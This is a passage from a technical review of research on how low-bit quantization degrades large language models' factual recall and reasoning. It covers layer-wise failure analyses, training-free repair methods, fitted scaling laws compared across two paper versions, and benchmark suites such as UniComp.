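Rounding two layers therefore cut accuracy from 100% to 41.65% on the more robust facts and to about a third overall, even though the other thirty layers were not rounded.

In the opposite test, the team kept the early layers at 8 or 4 bits and rounded only the later ones to 2. The activations stayed close to the original model's until the first 2-bit layer, where they immediately diverged. This shows that 2-bit layers add errors of their own, even when their input is accurate, as well as passing on earlier ones. Some parts of a layer are more fragile than others. When the team rounded only the query and key weights, which determine which tokens the model attends to, the 2-bit model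 still got 49% of the facts in the harder group right. When they rounded only the feed-forward weights, it got none right.

The layer-by-layer 2-bit figures cover only Llama, which may be an unusually bad case. In the same test at 4 bits, Llama and Mistral lost most of their accuracy in the first few layers, while Qwen3 and Gemma lost accuracy gradually across the whole network.

### Repairing the lost facts

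If 4-bit failures come from a weak signal, protecting that signal should recover lost facts. The team's repair has two stages and needs no training. The first stage keeps the most vulnerable weights at higher precision. In Llama and Mistral, these are the first two layers, kept at 8 bits, for an average of about 4.25 bits per weight. In Qwen3 and Gemma, they are the weights with extreme outliers in any layer, and the average is about 4.1 bits. The second stage finds the layer where the model is most confident and multiplies that layer's word scores by a factor between 2 and 9, depending on the model, to keep later noise from obscuring the answer.

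| Model | Facts lost at 4 bits | Recovered by protection | Recovered by both stages | Share of surviving facts that would have to break to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,116 | 67.9% | 75.2% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 507 | 66.9% | 81.3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 497 | 40.2% | 79.9% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 774 | 33.9% | 64.1% | 9% |

The full repair recovers 64% to 81% of the lost facts. The starting score is 0% only because the test used facts that the 4-bit model got wrong. Some of those facts were borderline, so any change to the model would bring some back. In the paper's own AWQ test on the same 2,116 Llama facts, an ordinary 4-bit model with no repair scored 28%, and even a 3-bit one scored 18%. That makes 28% a fairer baseline than zero, though the repair still does much better.

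The bigger gap is that Zhou and colleagues scored the repair only on lost facts, not on those that had survived. The table's last column, calculated from their counts, shows what share of the surviving facts the repair would have to break to cancel its gains. For Gemma, that share is only about one in eleven. The first stage probably does little harm, since it brings some weights closer to their original values. The second stage, which amplifies an intermediate layer, is riskier because later layers may correct a wrong first guess for some facts. Zhou and colleagues also don't describe choosing the amplification factor on separate facts, so the second stage's gains may be somewhat overstated.

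At 2 bits, neither these protections nor EoRA, a method that adds a small correction to the compressed weights, restored the lost accuracy. The paper gives no scores for this result, so a partial recovery is hard to rule out.

### Exam questions and word problems

An appendix extends the tests to MMLU and GSM8K, again with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Precision | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 63.4% | 56.8% |
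| 4 bits | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| 3 bits | 49.1% | 10.2% |
| 2 bits | 24.2% | 1.0% |

At 2 bits both scores were at chance, and the internal measurements looked much like those for factual recall. Attention was badly spread out from the first word of each GSM8K solution. The model wrote meaningless numbers and repeated itself, and its typical solution grew from 77 to 151 tokens.

The 3-bit results are harder to reconcile with the two-failure account. On the internal measurements, the 3-bit model resembles the 4-bit one, because its main activation directions drift from the original's in the early layers and then partly recover. Yet it kept about 63% of its chance-adjusted MMLU accuracy and only 18% of its GSM8K accuracy. Apparently, a network can look mostly intact on these measures and still lose most of its accuracy on word problems. The direction measurements come from a single pass over the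 text, so they can't capture errors that build up over written steps. The team notes that complex reasoning deserves separate investigation, and its study does not cover compressed activations.

### Why some inputs break first

*Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse models predicted 10,000 passages of web text after being compressed to 3 and 4 bits. Different compression methods tended to fail on the same passages. Across 50 pairs of compressed models, each pair made from one original, the errors had an average correlation of 0.82. The damage therefore seems to depend mostly on the original model and the text rather than on the particular rounding method.

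The passages that broke had smaller activations in the original model's upper layers, which is surprising, since large activations usually amplify rounding errors. The explanation lies in RMSNorm, a step that rescales activations before each part of a layer uses them:

RMSNorm(z) = z / RMS(z) × γ

where RMS(z) is the typical size of the values in z and γ is a learned weight for each dimension. Suppose an activation consists of 99 values of 1 and one outlier of 50. Its RMS is about 5.1, so the ordinary values shrink to about 0.2, and γ tends to suppress the outlier itself. Without the outlier, the RMS is 1 and the ordinary values stay at 1. Passages with fewer outliers thus start with smaller activations but feed larger ones into the next set of weights, where they amplify the rounding error.

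Chang and colleagues then copied clean activations into the upper half of 3-bit models. This helps show whether the last two layers lost influence in Wang's team's results because those layers were damaged or because their input was. The table gives the perplexity of Mistral-12B, compressed to 3 bits with AWQ, on the 10% of passages where compression did the most damage.

| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) |
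|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 5.60 |
| 3 bits | 8.67 |
| 3 bits, with the weights of the last 7 layers back at 16 bits | 8.05 |
| 3 bits, with clean attention outputs | 7.61 |
| 3 bits, with clean gate outputs | 6.13 |
| 3 bits, with clean feed-forward outputs | 6.05 |

Restoring the late weights barely helped, while clean gate outputs alone closed most of the gap. The gates' inputs mattered more than their weights. In Llama3-8B, clean inputs to the gates lowered perplexity to 6.53, compared with 10.45 when the gate weights were restored to 16 bits. So most of the damage in the late layers comes from noise passed on by earlier layers. The test used web text and did not measure factual recall, but it makes it less likely that rounding erases knowledge in the last layers.

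The same researchers also tested 3-bit Mistral-12B on PopQA. Accuracy fell most, by over 10%, on questions about moderately popular subjects, and least on those about the least and most popular. This adds to the evidence from Wu's team that quantization can damage rare facts comparatively little. However, the losses appear to be in percentage points, so accuracy on the least popular subjects may have fallen little because it was already low.

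### Which layers to protect

If quantization damage were concentrated in a few layers, a developer could store only those layers at higher precision. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested this on 22 tasks with nine models of up to 8 billion parameters. They quantized each model to 4 bits with nearest-value rounding, raised one layer at a time to 8 bits, and measured how much of the lost accuracy this recovered.

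The damage was mostly spread across many layers. Restoring about 20% of the layers recovered half of the loss, and restoring about half of them recovered three quarters. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where restoring the three most useful layers recovered essentially all of it.

They also found that activation patching was a poor guide to repair. In the patching tests, predictions depended most on the first and last feed-forward blocks, but protecting both layers recovered at most 13% of the loss in six of the nine models. Extra bits don't necessarily help in the same places as clean activations, so the subject token that stood out in the 4-bit patching tests doesn't by itself show which weights to protect.

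Studies also disagree about which layers are fragile. *MXSens* (2026), which rounds one layer at a time and measures the error in the final output, found that early layers were most sensitive in Llama and Mistral models and middle layers in Qwen1.5-7B. Zhou's team saw the same pattern in Llama and Mistral. In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, the second layer was the best one to restore in every Llama-3 model, but the last layer was the best one to restore in Mistral. Qwen3-8B had the most concentrated damage in their tests, whereas Zhou's team found its damage evenly spread. The studies used different rounding methods and tasks, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Only the finding that early layers are most fragile in Llama models looks dependable.

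Spending extra memory on finer rounding everywhere worked better than protecting layers. Hu and Ramachandran spent about 0.15 extra bits per weight either on switching from one scale per row to one per group of 128 weights or on restoring the best layers. In Llama-3-8B, smaller groups recovered 79% of the loss and layer protection recovered 45%. Smaller groups did better in all eight models that allowed the comparison, by 21 to 52 points, even though the researchers had chosen the layers using the same test questions. The 4-bit models repaired above already used groups of 128 before any layers were protected, so the two results are consistent.

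### Does 2-bit rounding always cause collapse?

It is debatable whether collapse at 2 bits is really a different kind of failure or just what a large enough error looks like. In a follow-up by the same group, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, split the signal-to-noise ratio of each rounded part of the network into three terms, measured in decibels:

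signal-to-noise = M + S − N

M is the size of the weights relative to their rounding error, S is how strongly a task's activations drive the original weights, and N is how strongly they drive the error. As GPTQ went from 8 bits down to 2, M fell steadily, S stayed the same and N hardly changed, so nothing abrupt happens where the errors first enter. The step between allowed values is five times larger at 2 bits than at 4, which makes the error's energy about 25 times larger. The break probably comes when errors of that size pass through many layers. The follow-up found that layers can shrink or amplify errors, and that larger models amplify them less. The lower amplification helped at 3 and 4 bits but not at 2, where Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all kept less than 9% of their chance-adjusted accuracy.

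How intact a network stays at 4 bits is also a matter of degree. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, saw no drastic internal change at 4 or 8 bits, and the number of inactive neurons stayed about the same. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used a more sensitive tool called a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable pattern in the text. In Gemma-2-2B, 99% of active features behaved almost as before at 8 bits, 51% at 6 bits and 12% at 4 bits. At 4 bits, 55% had changed beyond a loose resemblance, and the model's perplexity had already risen by 46%. The study used plain rounding with one scale per output channel, which is much coarser than GPTQ with groups of 128. Better 4-bit methods probably preserve far more,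 but the decline was gradual.

Collapse also depends on how the 2 bits encode the weights. In earlier work on scaling laws, Zhou and colleagues found that recall can survive 2 bits in larger models, given small rounding groups and enough calibration text. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) avoided collapse by using a vector codebook, which replaces a short block of weights, say eight, with the closest entry in a table of patterns instead of rounding each weight separately. Eight weights at 2 bits allow 65,536 combinations with either method, but the table's patterns can be placed close to the actual weights instead of on a fixed grid. In Llama-3.1-8B, after a rotation that spreads out outliers, the codebook cut the rounding error to 8% of the weights' energy, from 25% with ordinary rounding in groups of 128.

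Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini averaged 71.0% accuracy on seven question-answering tasks at full precision. At 2 bits, it scored near 29%, about chance, with ordinary methods and 61.8% with a codebook method that required no further training. A short training stage that adjusted only the codebook raised this to 63.8%, or about 83% of the full-precision score after adjusting for chance. Most of the gain came from the storage format alone, which weakens the conclusion that only retraining can fix 2-bit models. Zhou's team did say that the two failures they describe aren't strictly tied to particular bit widths.

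The recovery was much less complete on tasks that required longer answers, such as reasoning and coding. On these tasks, 2-bit codebook versions kept 51% of the original score for Phi-4-mini and 62% for Llama-3.1-8B, but about 100% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

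## Fitted laws that compare recall and reasoning

Examining a network's internals takes so much work that researchers have done it for only a few models and settings. To compare recall and reasoning more broadly, they can compress many models in many ways and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the scores. The law expresses each ability's sensitivity to bit width as a single exponent. The group that proposed signal degradation and computation collapse fitted such laws in two versions of one paper, which reported opposite main findings.

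In *Scaling Laws for Task-Stratified Knowledge in Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that recall was far more sensitive to bit width than the ability to use knowledge. In the revised version, published in July 2026, they found that reasoning was the most sensitive to bit width and described recall as sensitive to calibration instead.

### The 2025 version

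The team compressed six OPT models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, with GPTQ. On each model they tried every combination of four bit widths (2, 3, 4 and 8), four group sizes (32 to 1,024) and four calibration set sizes (8 to 4,096 samples), for a total of 384 runs.

They measured recall with two parts of LAMA. One draws on ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations, and the other on facts from Wikipedia passages. They called the other ability "utilization" and averaged four multiple-choice scores to measure it. Two came from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and two from commonsense tests called HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The formula was

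accuracy = K · N^a · (log2 B)^b · (log2 C)^c · G^d

where K is a constant, N is the number of parameters, C is the number of calibration samples and G is the group size. B is the number of bits per weight including the scales, so 4-bit weights in groups of 128 count as 4.16 bits. Each exponent gives roughly the percentage change in accuracy when the quantity it applies to grows by 1%.

The exponent on bit width, *b*, was 0.79 for recall and 0.26 for utilization. With groups of 128, going from 4 bits to 3 would therefore reduce a model's recall accuracy by about 16% but its utilization accuracy by only 5%. Recall also depended more than utilization on model size and the amount of calibration text. The formula accounted for 75% of the variation in recall scores and 84% of the variation in utilization scores.

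The team fitted raw accuracy without correcting for chance, which matters for the multiple-choice tests but hardly for recall. Suppose compression halves a model's chance-adjusted accuracy, from 0.40 to 0.20, on both kinds of test. Raw recall also halves, from 40% to 20%. Raw accuracy on a four-option test falls from 55% to 40%, a relative loss of only 27%, so the fitted exponent for that test would be less than half the one for recall.

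The distortion grows as a model's accuracy approaches chance. If adjusted accuracy halves from 0.10 to 0.05, raw accuracy on four-option questions drops by only 12%. The smaller OPT models probably score in that range on the harder tests. The utilization exponent was about a third of the recall exponent, so guessing alone could have produced the gap.

The team repeated the fit on Meta's LLaMA-2 models and again found recall more sensitive. But the utilization exponent was 0.66, more than twice the OPT value for the same tests, so the exponent depends heavily on the model family as well as the ability.

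### The 2026 formula

For the revision, Zhou and colleagues switched to Qwen3, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They held back six runs of the 32-billion-parameter version to check predictions. They also ran 42 more on three Llama-3 models, for a total of 293 runs.

They also expanded the tests to 14 and sorted them into three groups. Recall has five, including closed-book TriviaQA. "Application" has MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Easy. Reasoning has GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and three others: MathQA (word problems with five options), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine several facts) and OpenbookQA (elementary science). The new formula uses chance-adjusted accuracy:

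−ln(adjusted accuracy) = A · N^α · (log2 B)^β · (log2 C)^γ · G^δ

The left side measures failure. It is 0 for a perfect score and grows without limit as accuracy approaches 0. For example, it is 0.22 at an accuracy of 0.80, 0.51 at 0.60 and 1.20 at 0.30. This form keeps predicted accuracy between 0 and 1, which the 2025 formula did not guarantee.

A is a constant that differs between the three groups of tests. N, C and G have the same meanings as before, and B is now the plain bit width. A negative exponent means that more of something reduces failure, and a positive one means that it increases failure. The fitted values were:

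| Exponent | Qwen3 recall | Qwen3 application | Qwen3 reasoning | Llama-3 recall | Llama-3 application | Llama-3 reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (model size) | −0.315 | −0.409 | −0.405 | −0.249 | −0.447 | −0.373 |
| β (bit width) | −0.964 | −0.982 | −1.356 | −1.596 | −1.462 | −1.645 |
| γ (calibration samples) | −0.040 | −0.023 | −0.034 | −0.060 | −0.045 | −0.071 |
| δ (group size) | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.080 |

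For Qwen3, doubling the model's size lowers the left side by about 20% for recall and 24% for reasoning. Shrinking groups from 128 weights to 32 lowers it by 9% and 11%. Calibration matters much less, as going from 8 samples to 1,024 lowers it by only about 5% and 4%.

The claim that recall is the calibration-sensitive ability looks weak. It rests on the 95% confidence interval for γ, which excludes zero for recall (barely, at −0.078 to −0.002) but not for reasoning. The two estimates are nearly the same, and in Llama-3 the reasoning estimate is larger.

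### From 4 bits to 3

Dropping from 4 bits to 3 lowers log2 B from 2 to 1.585. With the Qwen3 exponents, the left side of the fitted law grows by a factor of (2 / 1.585)^0.964 = 1.25 for recall and (2 / 1.585)^1.356 = 1.37 for reasoning.

If a model scores 0.60 on both abilities at 4 bits, the left side is 0.51 for each. At 3 bits, the left side rises to 0.64 for recall and 0.70 for reasoning, giving accuracies of about 0.53 and 0.50. Recall therefore loses about 7 points and reasoning about 10.

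When recall and reasoning start at different scores, recall can lose more points even though reasoning is more sensitive under the formula. For example, the formula gives a drop in recall from 0.30 to 0.22, a loss of about 8 points, and a drop in reasoning from 0.80 to 0.74, a loss of about 6. Comparing these losses directly would wrongly suggest that recall is the more sensitive of the two. The reversal occurs because, under this formula, a test loses the most points when it starts near 0.4.

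The starting points also matter for the real Qwen3 models. The table gives the fitted formula's adjusted accuracies for four of them, using a group size of 128 and 128 calibration samples.

| Model | Recall, 4 bits | Recall, 3 bits | Share retained | Reasoning, 4 bits | Reasoning, 3 bits | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.08 | 0.04 | 53% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.19 | 72% | 0.39 | 0.27 | 70% |
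| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.26 | 76% | 0.48 | 0.37 | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.42 | 0.34 | 80% | 0.57 | 0.46 | 81% |

Compressing Qwen3-8B from 4 bits to 3 should reduce recall and reasoning accuracy by similar proportions. Reasoning has the steeper exponent but starts from a higher score, and the two effects cancel. In absolute terms, reasoning loses 11 points and recall loses 8. The headline claim that "reasoning is precision-critical" is correct about the exponent, but only the smallest models lose a clearly larger share of their reasoning accuracy than of their recall accuracy.

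The Llama-3 results further weaken the headline claim. Llama-3's exponents on bit width are −1.596 for recall and −1.645 for reasoning, so the left side grows by 45% and 47%. The confidence intervals for these exponents overlap almost completely, whereas the Qwen3 intervals (−1.078 to −0.849 for recall and −1.523 to −1.189 for reasoning) do not overlap. Llama-3's recall is more sensitive to bit width than Qwen3's reasoning. On this evidence, model family matters more than whether the task is recall or reasoning.

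The Llama-3 fit has far fewer runs, all at 3 or 4 bits, so it could miss a modest difference, but it does not confirm one.

### Why the headline changed

Almost everything changed between the two versions, so it isn't possible to say which change flipped the result.

The correction for chance is the most obvious possible explanation, because it removes a bias that made multiple-choice scores look robust, and the reasoning tests are mostly multiple choice.

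The tests also changed between the two versions. The 2025 version had no multi-step arithmetic. Most of its "utilization" tests became "application" tests in 2026, and ARC-Challenge moved to the reasoning group. Part of the difference between the two headline results therefore comes from comparing recall with differently labeled groups of tests. Application, the closest match to the old utilization group, has almost the same Qwen3 exponent as recall (−0.982 against −0.964), so the large 2025 gap disappeared even for similar tests.

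The recall tests also became broader. The 2025 version requires the right word to rank first, while the 2026 version accepts a right answer among the top five on its LAMA questions. A small rounding error that moves the right answer from first to second place counts as a failure under the 2025 rule but not the 2026 one.

OPT, released in 2022, was also trained on far less text than Qwen3. In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints and found that quantization degrades models less if they are larger or were trained on fewer tokens. The switch to Qwen3 could therefore have raised overall sensitivity to quantization, but their result doesn't explain why reasoning would become more sensitive than recall.

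In 2025 the team fitted accuracy directly, so a five-point error counted the same anywhere on the scale. In 2026 they fitted ln(−ln(adjusted accuracy)), which makes the step from 0.90 to 0.95 about five times as long as the step from 0.50 to 0.55, so high scores influence the exponents more.

The transformation also breaks down at zero, so the team dropped every result with an adjusted accuracy of 0.01 or less. They report only six such cases, all from the 0.6-billion-parameter model at 3 bits with groups of 1,024. That is hard to reconcile with their list of runs, which includes 80 runs at 2 bits in the fit, because the smallest model would surely have collapsed at 2 bits too. The exponents probably come from 3-bit and 4-bit runs plus a single 8-bit run per model, whereas a quarter of the 2025 runs were at 2 bits.

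If one ability collapses sooner than the other, leaving out collapsed models removes its worst results from the fit and makes it look more robust to quantization than it is.

The simplest way to separate these causes would be to apply the 2026 formula, with its chance correction, to the 2025 OPT scores. If recall still appeared far more sensitive, the reversal would have to be due to differences in the models or tests.

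### Which tests count as reasoning

The reasoning group mixes different skills. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA are four-option science questions, many of which a model can answer by remembering a fact. StrategyQA requires recalling several facts. Only MathQA and GSM8K mainly test calculation, and only GSM8K requires a free-form answer.

The Llama-3.1-8B scores from Zhou and colleagues' study of computation collapse give a rough check on what the average leaves out. GSM8K accuracy fell from 51.3% at 4 bits to 10.2% at 3 bits, whereas the predicted 3-bit score using the Llama-3 reasoning exponent is about 38%. Matching the measured drop would require an exponent of about −5.3 instead of −1.645.

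MMLU came out much closer to the formula. Its chance-adjusted accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.32, and the application exponent gives 0.36.

This comparison covers one model at one group size, and the two papers may have used different calibration text. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that accuracy falls much more suddenly on written arithmetic than on the other tests in its group, and that averaging them understates the damage. Fitting separate exponents for GSM8K and TriviaQA would better test whether quantization harms multi-step reasoning more than recall.

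### Smooth formulas and sudden drops

The formula fits the step from 4 bits to 3 much better than the whole range. Because it depends on log2 B, going from 8 bits to 4 raises the left side for Qwen3 recall by 48%, about twice the increase from 4 to 3. The formula therefore predicts that a recall score of 0.60 at 8 bits would fall to 0.47 at 4 bits. In the recall experiments on Qwen2.5 models, the actual drop was usually only one to three points. With one 8-bit run per model among dozens at lower precision, the data do little to constrain the fit at 8 bits.

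The formula also extrapolates unevenly to larger models. On the held-out Qwen3-32B runs, the average error was 2.9 points for application, 5.6 for reasoning and 9.5 for recall. The recall error is larger than the entire loss of recall that the formula predicts for a step from 4 bits to 3. The paper's discussion calls the extrapolation highly reliable but cites only the errors for application and reasoning.

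A threshold curve may fit better. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, found almost no damage until the bit width fell below a certain point, after which the damage rose steeply. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from different stages of training. With one scale per output channel, the damage was small at 4 bits and above and large at 3 bits.

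The threshold depends on group size. At 3 bits, larger groups worsened the loss on mathematics, but at 4 and 5 bits group size hardly mattered. A single exponent for group size, as in the 2026 formula, can't capture this difference.

Cheng's team therefore dropped the smooth formula and interpolated between measured settings. They tested this on group sizes of 32 and 512, which they had left out of the fit. The average prediction error on mathematics was 0.065 nats per token (a nat is a unit of prediction loss), compared with 0.333 for the best simpler method. On code, the errors were 0.116 and 0.678. Interpolation only worked for models they had already measured at other settings. For a new 1.4-billion-parameter model, the median loss of the earlier models predicted the loss on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts better than interpolation did.

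They also compared mathematics, code and multi-hop questions on twelve public models at 4 bits. The ability that degraded most differed between model families, and the size of the loss varied by a factor of about a hundred. This resembles the difference between Qwen3 and Llama-3, and makes a universal ranking of abilities look unlikely.

They used plain nearest-value rounding, which does more damage at 3 and 4 bits than the GPTQ method the Zhou group used. Unlike the Zhou group, they also scored how well a model predicts a given reference solution, one token at a time, so a mistake in one step never carried over into the next. Their mathematics scores could therefore miss much of the damage that compression does to a model's own reasoning. They didn't include a closed-book test of single facts.

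### Recall and reasoning at 2 bits

The 2026 version of the scaling paper reports a sharper contrast between recall and reasoning at 2 bits than any of its exponents indicate. Recall survives in models with at least 4 billion parameters if the groups are small and the calibration set is large enough, but reasoning fails regardless of group size or calibration set.

The fitted formula can't have produced this order, because it predicts the opposite. For Qwen3-8B with groups of 32 and 1,024 calibration samples, extending the formula to 2 bits gives 0.15 for recall and 0.19 for reasoning. Reasoning must fall faster below 3 bits than the formula predicts, as expected if there is a threshold.

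The finding seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who found that recall in Llama-3.1-8B collapsed completely at 2 bits, with a group size of 128 and 128 calibration passages. To rule out wording as the cause, they also tried all of ParaRel's phrasings for four types of fact, and accuracy at 2 bits was still zero.

Group size is the most likely explanation. In the 2025 experiments on OPT, group size had almost no effect of its own across all bit widths (an exponent of −0.0035), but at 2 bits the exponent was −0.09, so shrinking groups from 128 to 32 raised average accuracy by about 13%. Increasing the calibration set from 8 samples to 128 raised it by about 16%. These accuracy figures are averaged over recall and multiple-choice tests and not corrected for chance, so the effect on recall alone was probably larger.

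Because smaller groups need more scales, a "2-bit" model that still recalls facts is about 20% larger than one that doesn't.

The model family could also explain some of the difference, since Llama's early layers are unusually fragile. The looser scoring of the LAMA questions probably doesn't explain it, because the right answer ranked in the thousands in the collapsed Llama model, far outside the top five.

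It is also unclear how much recall "survives". The 2-bit Qwen3 models in the group's follow-up kept less than 9% of their chance-adjusted accuracy, so the word may mean that a small but usable amount of recall remains at the finest settings, while no usable reasoning does.

The contrast is still better evidence that reasoning fails first than the exponents are, because it doesn't depend on the shape of a curve or on leaving out collapsed models. However, the single reasoning score covers five tests, so it doesn't show whether the science questions failed as completely as GSM8K.

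It also applies only to GPTQ, which uses evenly spaced values. No choice of group size or calibration set restored reasoning with GPTQ, but the 2-bit codebook methods described earlier preserved some of it by storing the weights differently.

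## Benchmark suites that cover several kinds of task

The fitted laws average several tests into one score per ability, which hides the results of individual tests. With a benchmark suite, researchers run the same compressed model on many tests and report each result separately. They still have to decide which tests measure knowledge and which measure reasoning, and they have classified the same tests in contradictory ways.

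### UniComp

In *UNICOMP* (2026), von Rad, Cao and Geiger compared seven ways of compressing a model on more than 40 datasets. Two prune the model, and two use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original. The other three quantize: GPTQ and AWQ with 4-bit weights, and SmoothQuant with 8-bit weights and activations. The main models were the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

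Each compressed model gets a knowledge score and a reasoning score, each of which is the share of the original model's performance that it retains, averaged across tests. The knowledge score covers six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. The reasoning score covers GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, where the model writes a chain of thought before answering. The table gives the quantized versions' accuracy in percent.

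| Version | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Knowledge score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 bits | 61.38 | 53.50 | 76.80 | 30.20 | 33.33 | | |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 61.36 | 53.41 | 71.57 | 19.80 | 28.28 | 99.9 | 81.2 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 61.22 | 53.22 | 73.31 | 22.00 | 31.31 | 99.8 | 87.4 |
| SmoothQuant, W8A8 | 58.80 | 52.76 | 73.11 | 24.04 | 29.29 | 97.2 | 87.6 |
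| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 bits | 71.76 | 55.29 | 86.66 | 75.60 | 32.83 | | |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 70.75 | 54.35 | 86.58 | 72.60 | 33.30 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 70.75 | 54.35 | 86.58 | 72.20 | 29.80 | 99.0 | 95.4 |
| SmoothQuant, W8A8 | 71.14 | 55.55 | 85.76 | 74.03 | 31.35 | 99.5 | 97.5 |

With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama answered three fewer of about 14,000 MMLU questions correctly. It solved 69 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, and 52 fewer of the 500 MATH-500 problems, a drop of one third on MATH-500 that is too large to be chance. Qwen solved one fewer GSM8K problem and 15 fewer MATH-500 problems.

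Qwen's GPTQ and AWQ versions have identical scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K. The two methods round differently and should not agree that closely, so one row may contain figures copied from the other. Such an error would not change the conclusion that Qwen lost little, because the SmoothQuant version also stayed within one point of the original model on GSM8K and within two on MATH-500.

The reasoning score is noisy because a third of it comes from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions. Each accuracy measured on that benchmark has a margin of error of more than six points either way. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit GPTQ lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79.00 to 74.45 and MATH-500 accuracy from 67.40 to 60.80. The reasoning score was still 99% because the compressed model got eight more GPQA questions right.

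### The knowledge-bias claim

Von Rad and colleagues found that compression largely preserves factual recall but degrades multi-step reasoning, instruction following and performance in other languages, an overall pattern they call a knowledge bias. The strongest evidence comes from pruning, where Llama kept 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score after a method called Wanda removed half of its weights. The paper describes quantization as a partial exception, with a gap between the two scores of 10 to 19 points in Llama and less than four in Qwen.

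One explanation from Von Rad and colleagues is that small errors add up over a long chain of reasoning. Another is that researchers normally check new compression methods on tests such as MMLU and ARC, so the field has come to favour methods that do well on them. Von Rad and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

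Von Rad and colleagues also suspected the calibration set, which is usually web text with little step-by-step mathematics. To test this, they recalibrated some models on an equal mix of training questions from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, and the pruned models improved a great deal. Llama pruned with SparseGPT rose from 36.9% to 55.0% on GSM8K, and pruned Qwen rose from 43.2% to 59.0% on MATH-500.

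Quantized models did not benefit in the same way. With AWQ, Llama gained 4.6 points on GSM8K, but Qwen lost two, and neither changed by more than two points on MATH-500. The new calibration set also lowered scores on other tasks. Qwen fell from 79.6% to 54.7% on HellaSwag and from 54.4% to 42.5% on ARC-Challenge, even though the set included ARC-Challenge training questions.

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that quantization is much less sensitive than pruning to the choice of calibration text. This is true of the reasoning scores but hard to reconcile with a 25-point loss on HellaSwag. AWQ is also the only quantization method in their published comparison. Liu and colleagues found GPTQ far more sensitive to calibration text than AWQ, so the choice of text might benefit GPTQ models where it did not benefit AWQ models.

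The experiment makes it unlikely that calibration text explains Llama's loss on MATH-500 under AWQ. Accumulating errors could explain it, but so could the difficulty of the problems, since the original Llama solved only 30% of them, while the original Qwen solved 76%.

### What the knowledge score leaves out

None of UniComp's six knowledge tests requires the model to produce a fact, and three of them hardly test facts at all. In HellaSwag the model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, in PIQA the better of two ways to do an everyday task, and in WinoGrande the noun that a pronoun refers to. In their study of signal and noise, Zhou and colleagues put these three tests and ARC-Easy in a "commonsense" group. Performance on this group degraded less under 3-bit compression than performance on their knowledge and reasoning groups. They put only one of UniComp's six tests, MMLU,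 in the knowledge group, and they put ARC-Challenge in the reasoning group.

Direct recall tests on the same models at 4 bits gave different results from UniComp. In UniComp, the GPTQ version of Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.9% of its knowledge score, while the one in the ParaRel experiment lost 27% of the facts that the original knew, a figure that does not subtract any facts it gained. Qwen2.5-7B lost 5% of its LRE accuracy under GPTQ, while in UniComp it lost 4% on MATH-500 and almost nothing on GSM8K.

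UniComp found that compressed models can still pick the right option, which is easier than recalling the answer unaided. The knowledge-bias claim therefore doesn't contradict the studies that found that recall is fragile.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, measured how much easier. They compressed or deliberately damaged eight models, and asked the same questions in several formats. They then fitted a rate of decline to each combination of task and format:

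share retained = exp(−n × h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of that task in that format, after a correction for chance. Under GPTQ and two pruning methods, n was typically about 1.4 times as large when the model had to write a short answer as when it chose among candidates. If a model kept 80% of its accuracy on a multiple-choice test, it would keep about 73% on the same questions with written answers. The size of this effect depends on the assumed chance level. When Wang and Bagci set chance to zero for all written answers, choosing was more robust than writing in only five of the eight models.

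They also found that some kinds of knowledge failed sooner than others. Recall of the capitals of well-known countries was among the last abilities to fail in every model, while MMLU questions in subjects such as history and nutrition were more fragile than the average task. Among the capitals, those with rarer names failed first. Once they had accounted for how often the capital's name appeared in a large sample of training text, the frequency of the country's name made no consistent difference.

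This may resolve the conflict over rare facts. Wu and colleagues found that quantization spared obscure facts, but they sorted facts by the popularity of the subject, not by how common the answer was. Wang and Bagci tested this only with capitals and school science questions.

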